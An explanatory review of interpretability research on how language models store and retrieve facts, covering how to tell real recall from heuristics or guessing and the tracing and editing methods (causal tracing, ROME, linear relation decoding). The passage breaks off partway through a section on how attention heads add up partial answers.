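# Separating Retrieval Machinery from Stored Facts in Language Models

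## What a language model stores and what it uses to look things up

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and by training on web-scale text it also learns many facts. Given the words "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". Those words don't contain the answer, so the answer must come from the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. A small research model has around a hundred million parameters. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, describe a large model as having hundreds of billions, with the link between Michael Jordan and basketball stored somewhere among them.

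A language model's parameters have to contain both stored facts and the machinery that retrieves them. A stored fact is a triple of subject, relation and value, such as (France, capital, Paris). The retrieval machinery consists of the components and steps that turn a question into the stored value, whatever that value is. A page or two might describe how the machinery works, and the same description would apply to Peru and Japan. The facts can't be summarized this way, because the capital of France gives no clue to the capital of Peru. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, therefore has a practical interest in how much of a model is retrieval machinery and how much is stored facts.

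### One prompt, layer by layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back in. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last word, "is", into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should score highest.

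Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from earlier words to the current one. The MLP then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds something to it. Because the MLP has no access to other positions, the vector over "is" can't contain information about France until an attention head moves it there.

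Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced this in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters in 12 layers of 12 heads. They wrote fifteen phrasings of the capital question and filled each with fifteen countries. After every layer, they converted the vector at the last position into token scores, as though the model ended there. The country's name becomes noticeable in these scores at layer 9, counting from 0, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10.

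To find the components responsible, they used ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see what the model loses. They replaced a head's contribution with its average over all the prompts, which removes the details specific to one country, and measured how far the score of the right capital fell. Two of the 144 heads mattered most, head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10. Both attend mainly to the country's name and copy it to the last position. The MLP layer that follows strengthens or cancels what individual heads have written, and a deep MLP layer adds a vector that pushes the result towards the capital. Lv and his co-authors compare this last step to calling a function, get_capital(X), in which the heads supply X. Interpretability researchers use the term "circuit" for a subset of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour in this way.

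Other researchers have traced the same kind of prompt and put the steps in a different order. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a deeper model, the heads extract the capital itself from the country's position and depend on MLP layers near the start of the network to do so. On that account, the vector over "France" already contains "Paris" before any head moves it. *Attention Satisfies* (2023) gives a similar order for "LeBron James professionally plays", where MLP layers supply basketball at the athlete's name and attention then carries it to the end. The roles are broadly the same in all of these accounts, with heads moving information and MLP layers doing much of the lookup, but they overlap. When Lv and colleagues fed the bare vector for a country into head 8 of layer 9, some correct capitals came out, so a head that moves information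 also seems to store part of the table.

### A short program and a long table

A language model's retrieval machinery and stored facts resemble a program and its database. A lookup routine needs only a few instructions to find the row that matches a key and return its value. The same routine works for a table of two hundred countries or two hundred million customers. Someone who reads the routine can understand how every query works, but must still read the rows to learn what they contain.

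A neural network can do this with one multiplication. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, build on an old design, the Hebbian memory. Give each subject a key vector $k_j$ and its value a vector $v_j$, and add up their products into a grid of numbers, $W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$. Multiplying the grid by the key for France, say $k_i$, gives

$$W k_i = v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_i).$$

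The first term is the vector for Paris, scaled. The sum is cross-talk from all the other facts, and it stays small as long as the keys are nearly perpendicular. The facts are stored in the entries of $W$. The routine that looks them up is "multiply by $W$", and its description stays the same length as the table grows.

Garcia et al. also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten as a memory of this type, in which the layer's neurons prepare the keys, provided the stored examples are varied enough. This gives the database picture some support, but it doesn't show that a given layer is a database, because the proof also covers layers that compute something general. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly observed that, over a finite set of inputs, any single neuron can be described as a lookup table that lists its output for each input. The important question is whether the neuron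 also has a shorter description. A neuron that responds to vertical edges in images does, but the team argued that the table is the only description available for a neuron in a network that only recalls arbitrary facts.

A row in a database has an address, but each fact in $W$ adds a little to many of the numbers, so each number combines contributions from many facts. Trained networks appear to do something similar, called superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in small networks that had to compress, for example, 80 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the most important features when all of them were often active, but when features were rarely active, the networks stored extra ones in directions that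 were not quite perpendicular, which caused some interference.

Facts seem well suited to this treatment, since a text rarely mentions many subjects at the same word. That experiment used tiny networks and synthetic data, and the researchers were careful about generalising from it. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single heads in full-sized models also respond to several unrelated things. Deleting one neuron is therefore unlikely to remove exactly one fact.

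### Why the table resists shortening

Suppose a table pairs 200 countries with 200 capitals, one each, at random. There are 200! possible pairings, so specifying one takes $\log_2(200!) \approx 1{,}245$ bits, or a little over six bits per country, not counting the bits needed to store the names. A cleverer code doesn't help, because there are so few strings of 1,225 bits or less that under one pairing in 500,000 could have a description that saves even twenty bits. No rule or other knowledge yields facts like these, so they are incompressible and a model has to use bits to store them.

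Garcia and colleagues use the same count to derive a lower bound on model size. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, then any family of models that can store every possible table needs parameters at least in proportion to the number of keys times the logarithm of the number of values. Doubling the number of facts therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of parameters. No comparable bound requires the retrieval machinery to grow.

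This floor applies to models that must be able to store any possible table, but the real table of facts has some order in it. A country's capital is often its largest city, for example. Such a rule of thumb improves guesses about unseen cases but leaves exceptions, such as Canberra, to be memorised. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of English plurals, most of which add an "s", while "child" needs an entry of its own. Rules of thumb shorten the table, sometimes by a lot, but the model still has to store whatever they don't predict.

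The length of the table also depends on how many rare facts one counts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as roughly following a power law, in which a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. The rare facts form the long tail, and though each seldom matters, together they matter a lot. In an idealised case with a million facts, where the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the top thousand account for about 52% of all mentions and the other 999,000 for the remaining 48%.

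Language models learn rare facts poorly. A fact's average contribution to the weight updates is proportional to how often it appears, so a rare fact produces only occasional updates, which later text can overwrite. The model can often reduce its error more easily by predicting a generic continuation than by learning the specific one. Badhe and colleagues also cite work by Barron and White in which models with little capacity favour rules, while larger ones use parameters to store factual pairings. If that holds generally, much of what a bigger model adds is more rare facts, and there is no natural point at which a model would have learned them all.

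### What a successful separation would have to show

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. If most of a model's complexity is a lookup table, an explanation can describe the lookup routine and treat the rest as a list, so the mechanism left to explain may be small. If most of it is heuristics, the mechanism may not be small. A heuristic is a narrow learned rule that covers a limited set of inputs, including inputs that were not in the training data. For example, image models can identify a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. Someone has to find such a rule to predict what it will do with a new photograph, because a list of past answers isn't enough. There may be an enormous number of these rules, though researchers dispute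 how many of the heuristics in language models are really memorised content.

Even if 95% of a model with 100 billion parameters were a lookup table of stored facts, five billion parameters would remain to be explained. That is more than forty times the size of GPT-2 small, which nobody has fully explained.

A description of the machinery supports the favourable answer only if it works for facts that weren't used to build it. A description built on fifteen countries should predict which heads matter for a sixteenth, and a really general one should also work for other relations. So far, some of the machinery looks general and some looks tied to one relation. Of the two heads that Lv and colleagues singled out, the one in layer 10 is active across a variety of tasks, while the one in layer 9 is inactive when the prompt has nothing to do with countries. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks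 in Transformer Language Models* reports that four of the seven heads that fetch the capital are also used in other tasks.

To test whether a language model's retrieval machinery is separate from its stored facts, researchers first need to sort its correct answers, because an answer that comes from a rule of thumb or a calculation is not evidence of how the model looks up facts. They can then trace the retrieval path for many facts and try to interpret the lookup step neuron by neuron.

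The size of the table also needs to be measured, because without a number "mostly table" is only an impression. One way is to train models on random data, where no rule can help, and measure how many bits they retain per parameter. Another, which doesn't require access to the weights, is to question successive models about obscure facts and check whether newer ones fit the same knowledge into fewer parameters.

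The last requirement is to be able to change the facts without disturbing the retrieval machinery, or the reverse. Garcia and colleagues did the first of these in a small model. They trained a one-layer transformer on synthetic text about books and their authors, with the facts stored in a pre-built MLP layer that stayed frozen. They then replaced that layer with a new one in which some of the authors were changed, with no further training. With 10% of the facts edited, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines getting the new facts right, keeping the unedited ones and handling paraphrase. The best rival editing method scored 0.550. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2% on words that were not facts.

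This separation is very clean, largely because the design put the facts in one replaceable part from the start. The parts still had to be compatible. Attention delivers a slightly noisy version of each key, and in a related experiment an MLP layer that answered every exact key correctly still failed inside the transformer until its answers were correct by some margin.

An ordinary model has no such part to remove. Researchers have edited facts in ordinary models by changing MLP weights, and their success supported the idea that MLP layers work as a key-value store. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to reassess that idea. A successful edit shows that the changed weights can determine the answer, but not that the original fact was stored in them, because the edit could have added a second, stronger association on top of the first. Two more demanding tests are to cut memorised content out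 of an ordinary model's weights and check what general ability survives, and to train a model from scratch with a separate memory for its facts.

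## Sorting correct answers into recall, rules of thumb and computation

If a language model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored her birthplace or matched a Swedish-sounding name to Sweden. The output is the same either way. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to criticise two influential studies of recall, which looked only at correct predictions and assumed they were all recalled facts. To sort correct answers, a researcher needs to know how a model could produce them without recalling a stored fact.

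### Three kinds of task

In the fourth of its "Fact Finding" posts (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team classified tasks by how much earlier examples help with new ones. In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples help only by showing how common each answer is overall. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is of little use for naming Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalisation task, such as arithmetic, earlier examples teach a rule that also works on unseen cases. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention the statement 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning how numbers compare, without having read it.

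The team explains the difference with two types of feature. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", describes an input so specifically that it is little use for generalising. A macrofeature, such as "first name is George", describes an input in general terms that apply to many examples. Macrofeatures can be irrelevant to a task. For example, many athletes have the first name George, but knowing this barely helps to predict their sport. A task is pure memorisation if the model has no relevant macrofeature when it does the lookup. "Plays basketball" would predict an athlete's sport perfectly, but the model only has that feature once it has found the answer.

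The team illustrates this with coloured points on a plane. In one dataset, each point is red or blue at random, so a model can learn the colours only by memorising every point. In the other, the colours form a checkerboard of nine squares, so a model can predict a new point's colour by working out which square it is in. The team also argues that a pure lookup has no readable intermediate steps, because such steps would need relevant macrofeatures.

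Many tasks fall between these two, and the team calls them memorisation with rules of thumb. English plurals are an example, because most follow a rule but a few are irregular. These exceptions differ from noise because they have a correct answer, such as "children" for "child", which a perfect model has to store. If the colours in a checkerboard were partly random, the best possible answer for a new point would be a probability.

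A second type of rule of thumb links two attributes of the same thing. Suppose a point's position doesn't predict its colour or shape, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points are nearly always crosses. Storing the two attributes together then takes fewer bits than storing them separately. With 1,000 points, half of them blue, the colours take 1,000 bits. If shape matches colour 95% of the time, the shapes take only about 286 more bits, compared with another 1,000 if shape were unrelated to colour.

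The team tested its approach on the sports of 1,500 athletes because this seemed close to pure memorisation. Even there, a simple classifier that saw only the vector for the last piece of an athlete's name predicted the sport better than an uninformed guess. The team ignored such clues because the model did much better than the clues could explain. That seems reasonable for a model that names nearly every sport correctly, but it would be riskier for a question such as native language, where the name alone is often enough to answer.

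*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines a stricter version of pure memorisation. Its "arbitrary facts" are questions whose correct answers are random and independent of each other, as birthdays nearly are. However many birthdays a model has learned, its chance of guessing a new one stays at about one in 365. In an earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala also predict how often a model will get such facts wrong. Their prediction applies to models straight out of pretraining whose probabilities match the frequencies of real text. If half of all posts about who ate what for lunch appear exactly once in the training data, such a model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. They find no statistical reason for a model to make these errors on facts that follow from a rule.

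### Incompressible relative to what else is known

Whether a fact needs its own storage depends on what else the model has stored. A table of 10,000 cities and their continents takes about 25,850 bits if there are six continents, all equally common. A model that already stores each city's country needs to store only the continents of 200 countries, which takes about 517 bits, and some extra entries for cities in countries that span two continents, such as Turkey and Russia.

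Information theory expresses this as conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. In this example,

$$H(\text{continent}) \approx 2.6 \text{ bits per city}, \qquad H(\text{continent} \mid \text{country}) \approx 0.$$

A model has to store a city's continent in full, which takes about 2.6 bits, unless it already knows the city's country, in which case the continent takes almost no extra storage. Knowing the continent also reduces the storage needed for the country by about 2.6 bits, but more remains to be stored. If the cities were spread evenly over the 200 countries, each city's country would take about 7.6 bits, or about 5 once the continent was known.

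A model may still fail to derive a fact that follows from others it has stored. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested this with questions that join two facts through an unstated link. It excluded questions that a model could guess, and counted only those where the model knew both facts separately. Without writing out any steps, the best models correctly answered over 80% of these questions when the link was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in a question asking who won a certain prize in the year a certain author was born. The gap was much smaller when the models wrote out their reasoning.

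A fact can be compressible in principle and still take up extra storage in a model that can't combine the relevant facts in the time it has to answer. Whether an answer counts as recall or computation therefore depends on the model and how it answers.

### Four ways to complete a factual prompt

Saynova and her co-authors built PrISM, a procedure that makes a separate test set for each model. It sorts the model's predictions into four categories. A prediction counts as generic language modelling if it isn't a fact of the right type, such as a place for a question about location. It counts as guesswork if it isn't confident, and as heuristics recall if it depends on surface cues or doesn't rest on the subject and relation together. A prediction that avoids all three problems counts as exact fact recall.

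The researchers used seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and capital, with several phrasings of each. They took the three most likely predictions from each of three models, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They classed a prediction as confident if it appeared in the top three for at least five phrasings, and as a guess if it appeared for only one. To estimate whether a model had memorised a subject, they used Wikipedia page views for 2019, with a cut-off at 1,000.

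Three filters look for surface cues:

- The lexical filter checks whether the answer appears in the subject's name.
- The name filter gives the model a prompt such as "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and checks whether its answer to the original question is among the ten most likely continuations.
- The prompt filter replaces the subject with a word such as "He" or "It", and checks whether the answer is still among the top ten.

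| Scenario | How the examples arise | Example from GPT-2 XL | Prompts for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that stop before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real but little-viewed subjects; the answer appears for one phrasing only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) | 3,282 |
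| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects; the answer appears for at least five phrasings and one type of cue explains it | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | 8,352 |
| Exact fact recall | Real, widely viewed subjects; the answer is correct, appears for at least five phrasings and triggers no filter | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 |

The 1,322 prompts for exact recall in GPT-2 XL cover just 191 facts. The thresholds are strict because PrISM is meant to collect clean examples of each scenario, not to classify every answer a model gives.

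The team also applied its filters to CounterFact, a dataset that many studies of factual recall use. GPT-2 XL correctly completes 1,209 of its items, and 510 of these may rest on heuristics. The prompt filter alone flagged 335, the name filter alone flagged 155, and both flagged another 20. In addition, 365 items have subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. The two groups share 172 items, so 703 items have at least one problem. Of the remaining 506, 478 have a popular subject, or about 40% of the total, and 28 have no popularity score.

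These counts could be wrong in either direction. A flag shows only that a cue was available, and a model that could guess Lindgren's birthplace from her name could also have stored it. CounterFact has only one phrasing per fact, so nobody could check the 478 for consistency, and some may be lucky guesses. A few items are also broken. Eight contain the word "not", as in "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", where the dataset counts "medicine" as correct.

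The choice of examples also affects what interpretability methods find. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. For exact fact recall, the important states were in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, as earlier work had found. For guesses and generic text, they were in late layers at the end of the prompt. Heuristics recall had no single decisive location. When the three factual scenarios (exact recall, heuristics recall and guesses) were mixed in roughly equal parts, the average showed the pattern for exact recall, even though about two thirds of the prompts didn't follow it.

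Similarly, when the researchers blocked the last position in GPT-2 XL from attending to the subject, the probability of the predicted answer fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. For invented subjects, the probability changed little. A small classifier given only the causal-tracing results identified the right scenario for 73% to 78% of held-out prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

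The four scenarios seem to differ inside the model, but part of the difference could come from how the team collected the prompts. The heuristics prompts all have invented subjects and the recall prompts all have well-known ones, so a classifier could partly be separating unfamiliar names from familiar ones. The researchers also report that their results changed when they used low-probability predictions, which suggests their test for confidence needs work.

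### Memorised text that the model could have guessed

The same problem arises with verbatim memorisation. Researchers often count a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens from its training data, outputs exactly the next 32. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides such passages into three groups. Models recite text that appears many times in the training data, reconstruct predictable templates, and recollect other passages they have seen only rarely.

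Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these groups correspond to different processes in the model. They trained image-recognition networks to sort passages into the groups from the attention weights of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. If two groups involve different attention patterns, the networks should be able to distinguish them. They rated each scheme by its lowest F1 score for any group. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The scheme of Prashanth and colleagues scored 64.7%, with many errors in the recollect group.

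Of the 54 schemes that Dentan and his co-authors tried, the best scored 89.0% with three classes: not memorised, guessed and recalled. After they adjusted for three classes being easier to tell apart than four, it scored 83.6%, against 63.7% for the best four-class scheme.

In this scheme, a passage counts as guessed if its continuation follows a counting or repeating template, or overlaps heavily with the opening. One example is a piece of drawing code in which each line repeats the one before with the numbers raised by one. A model that had never seen this code could still continue it correctly. Among memorised passages in the largest model, the guessed ones depended on attention in the lower layers, most strongly at layer 6, and the recalled ones depended on the final layers.

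Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of extractable text is guessed, but they give no overall figure. They studied only Pythia models, partly because the test requires the full training data. Their "recalled" class contains everything the template and overlap rules miss, so it could include text that is predictable for some other reason, such as a stock phrase.

### A checklist for sorting answers

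A researcher can apply the following checks to a new set of questions. Each check fails in some cases, and a correct answer that passes all of them is only probably recall.

1. Replace the subject with an invented or unseen one. If the model gives the same answer just as confidently, a cue probably produced it. If the answer changes and is correct for each new input, as with sums, the model is probably computing. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on simulated laboratory problems, varies this by keeping the wording of a task and changing the hidden truth, so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. The check can fail because invented names carry cues of their own. GPT-2 XL linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, and Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 cases in which it made a confident prediction about an invented subject that none of their filters could explain. Changing the truth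 also works only if the task supplies enough information to find the new answer.

2. Compare the model with predictors that know only base rates and simple associations. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) did this for BERT, an early language model, on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. It used a simple word-based classifier and two versions of BERT with some or all of their parameters reset to random values. If any of these got a fact right, it counted as easy. By this standard, 668 of 977 questions about native language were easy, but only 2 of 702 about capitals. For the genre relation, one automatically written prompt scored 96.1% on easy facts and 0.3% on hard ones, so nearly all its success could have come from common answers. The comparison covers only the cues that these predictors can pick up, and a language model may use subtler ones. It also discards facts that the model has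 really stored, if their answers happen to be common.

3. Remove subjects whose names give the answer away. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, did this for LAMA by deleting questions where the subject's name contained the answer or where BERT associated the person's name with it. According to *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), on one part of LAMA this lowered the score of a model called CoLAKE from 28.8 to 20.4. Some of that fall may be lost guesses and some may be facts the model knew. Filters also miss cues. The name filter in PrISM covers only people, so "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" → "Japan" counts as exact recall, although the name of the genre sounds Japanese. Name cues may matter less in some settings, too. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found no systematic bias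 from real names when the model had to identify the subject from context, though it tried only a limited set of common names.

4. Ask the same question in several ways. An answer that appears for only one phrasing is probably a guess. This check can't separate recall from a consistent heuristic, since GPT-2 XL made "Serok Nuvrome" a citizen of Ukraine in six different phrasings. It can also miss facts that a model has stored weakly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models which almost never produced the right author of a book still preferred the right name to a random one at least half the time. That is weak evidence, because half is what chance would give with two options, but it does show that a model's apparent knowledge depends on the form of the question.

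5. Ask for an arbitrary detail that the model could hardly infer. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) applied this to a life-science benchmark where models predict whether development programmes advanced. The researchers gave the model no evidence, asked it for the recorded outcome and allowed it to answer "unknown". Its answers agreed with its earlier predictions 94% of the time. It could also estimate how many programmes the database listed, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between its numbers and the real ones. A model might estimate such a count from how famous the subject is, although here the correlation held among subjects of similar prominence. Simply asking whether a model recognises a source is less informative. In *TwinLab-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.3 on the nine tasks whose source it could name and 43.2 on the 22 whose source it didn't recognise. Memory may not have helped, or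 the model may have learned more from those sources than it could report.

6. Check how often the subject is likely to appear in the training data. Correct answers about obscure subjects are more likely to be guesses, which is why PrISM uses page views. But a cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models on scholarly references and found that recall depends on model size and topic frequency together, with larger models extending further into rarely cited work. A limit of 1,000 page views could therefore be about right for GPT-2 XL and much too high for a model a hundred times its size, which would lead a researcher to dismiss real recall as guessing.

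## Tracing the path by which a fact is retrieved

Once researchers have a set of answers that probably come from recall, they can look for the parts of the model that produced them. Some search the weights for components that resemble a lookup, while others change parts of a running model and see which changes alter the answer. Much of this work has focused on the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and so have the most room for a large table of facts.

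### MLP layers as key-value memories

The formula for an MLP layer already looks like a lookup, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out. With constant terms left out, it is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, and each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The function $f$ typically turns negative numbers into zero. The layer compares $x$ with every key, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the layer adds to the residual stream. The model in their experiments had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 65,536 keys in total.

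To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled ten keys from each layer and collected the 25 passages of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television series. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to passages that shared a last word, while those in the upper layers responded to passages that shared a topic.

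The values were harder to interpret. Geva and her co-authors converted each value into token scores and checked whether its top token matched the word that followed the example that activated the key most strongly. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. In the first ten layers they almost never matched.

These results support the idea that MLP layers match patterns and add something in response, but the patterns aren't facts. A key that responds to text ending in a time range works on sentences the model has never seen, so it is closer to a heuristic than to a stored fact. A typical input also activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. If an MLP layer stores facts, it probably spreads each one over many neurons.

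### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the states inside a model that matter for recalling a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times.

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally ("Seattle") and the researchers save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes the right answer less likely.
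3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one layer and one position, and let the model continue.

The effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus the probability in the second. If this effect is large, the state carries much of the information the model needs to answer.

They ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. At that position, restoring the output of one MLP layer recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

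A restored state in an early layer might help only because later MLP layers can then do the lookup. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored states again while freezing the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restored states in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause this change. The lookup therefore seems to happen in the MLP layers around the middle of the network.

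The position also limits what the MLP layers could be adding, because a model of this type processes text from left to right. At "Needle" it hasn't yet reached "is in downtown", so whatever these layers add there has to be about the Space Needle in general. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers together add properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

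### What editing a fact proves

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts directly in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory $W$, like the Hebbian memory in which each fact adds a little to many numbers. To make the memory return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, ROME changes $W$ to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top .$$

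Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the fraction adds the difference between the wanted value and the current one. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the other keys and keeps the change away from directions they use heavily. ROME finds $k_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging the layer's activity over short random texts that end with the name. It finds $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a".

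After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a test of 10,000 facts. Fine-tuning one layer scored 99.6%, so that test does little to distinguish the methods. A harder test, which used false statements, gave stronger evidence. There, ROME's edits carried over to other phrasings without spreading to other subjects, while rival methods achieved only one of the two.

Peter Hase and his co-authors found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that causal tracing results were "very weakly predictive of edit success". Researchers could often change a fact just as well in layers that tracing did not single out, although editing should work best in the layer that tracing identifies if that layer stores the fact.

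Tracing could be defended on the grounds that inserting a new fact is a different task from finding an old one, but Hase and his co-authors found it was also a poor guide to where edits worked on tasks closer to tracing. These included erasing a fact, strengthening a fact the model already knew, and making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. A better defence is Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, since an edit should then work in many of them. The residual stream makes this plausible, because whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers. But if an edit can work almost anywhere, its success in one layer is not evidence that the original fact was there.

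Another worry, which Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) credit to Jacques Thibodeau in *Summing Up The Facts*, is that ROME may insert a "loud" fact that drowns out the original. Niu and colleagues raise a similar objection. Causal tracing still shows which states carry information about the subject when the model answers.

### Enrichment, propagation and extraction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) describes retrieval in three steps. In subject enrichment, MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. In relation propagation, attention carries information about the relation to the end of the prompt. In attribute extraction, attention heads in later layers move the requested attribute from the subject's position to the end of the prompt.

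Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, summarise the evidence. To test enrichment, the researchers measured how many words related to the subject they could decode from its vector. Switching off MLP layers across a span of ten layers cut this rate by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. To test extraction, they blocked attention from the last position to the subject at different depths, which did the most damage in the middle and upper layers.

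In database terms, the model fetches the subject's whole row before it identifies which column is needed to answer the question. The same fetching step could then serve every relation, and only the choice of column would need to differ.

Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how simple that choice is. They took the vector $s$ for a subject in the middle of the model and asked whether one linear formula could replace all the later layers:

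$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r .$$

Here $o$ is the vector just before the model's answer, and $W_r$ and $b_r$ depend only on the relation. Finding $W_r$ took no training, only measuring how the output changes with small changes in $s$ for a few examples and averaging the results. For the relation "plays the instrument", a formula that takes Miles Davis to the trumpet should also take John Coltrane to the saxophone.

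Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula on 47 relations, and for nearly half of them it gave the model's own answer most of the time. According to Kowshik and Feucht, it worked very well for the gender a model associates with an occupation but poorly for a company's chief executive. Hernandez and colleagues also ran the formula backwards to calculate a change to $s$ that should make the model say Miles Davis played the guitar. Making this change altered the model's answer slightly more reliably than substituting the vector of a real guitarist.

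Where a linear formula works, the subject's vector must already contain the attribute, so $W_r$ reads the attribute rather than storing it. This supports the view that retrieval machinery is separate from stored facts. Where the formula fails, part of the lookup may happen later in the model. Although the formula is short, $W_r$ has almost 17 million entries for each relation in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. A much simpler matrix might work equally well.

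### Adding up one answer

In the three-step account, later heads extract the right attribute along a single path. Chughtai and colleagues found that the model Pythia-2.8b instead adds up several partial answers, most of which would be wrong or incomplete alone. They used 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations.

Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the fact that each layer adds to the residual stream. The model's final score for a word (its logit) is therefore approximately a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP layers. Chughtai and his co-authors went further and divided each head's contribution according to the words it attended to. They found four mechanisms at the last position of the prompt:

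- Subject heads attend to the subject and add its attributes, whether or not the question asks for them. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still add "basketball".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and add many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with almost no regard for the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
- MLP layers add many possible answers for the relation, without favouring the right one.

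Head 15 of layer 22 is a mixed head. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it makes the following contributions to three words:

| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

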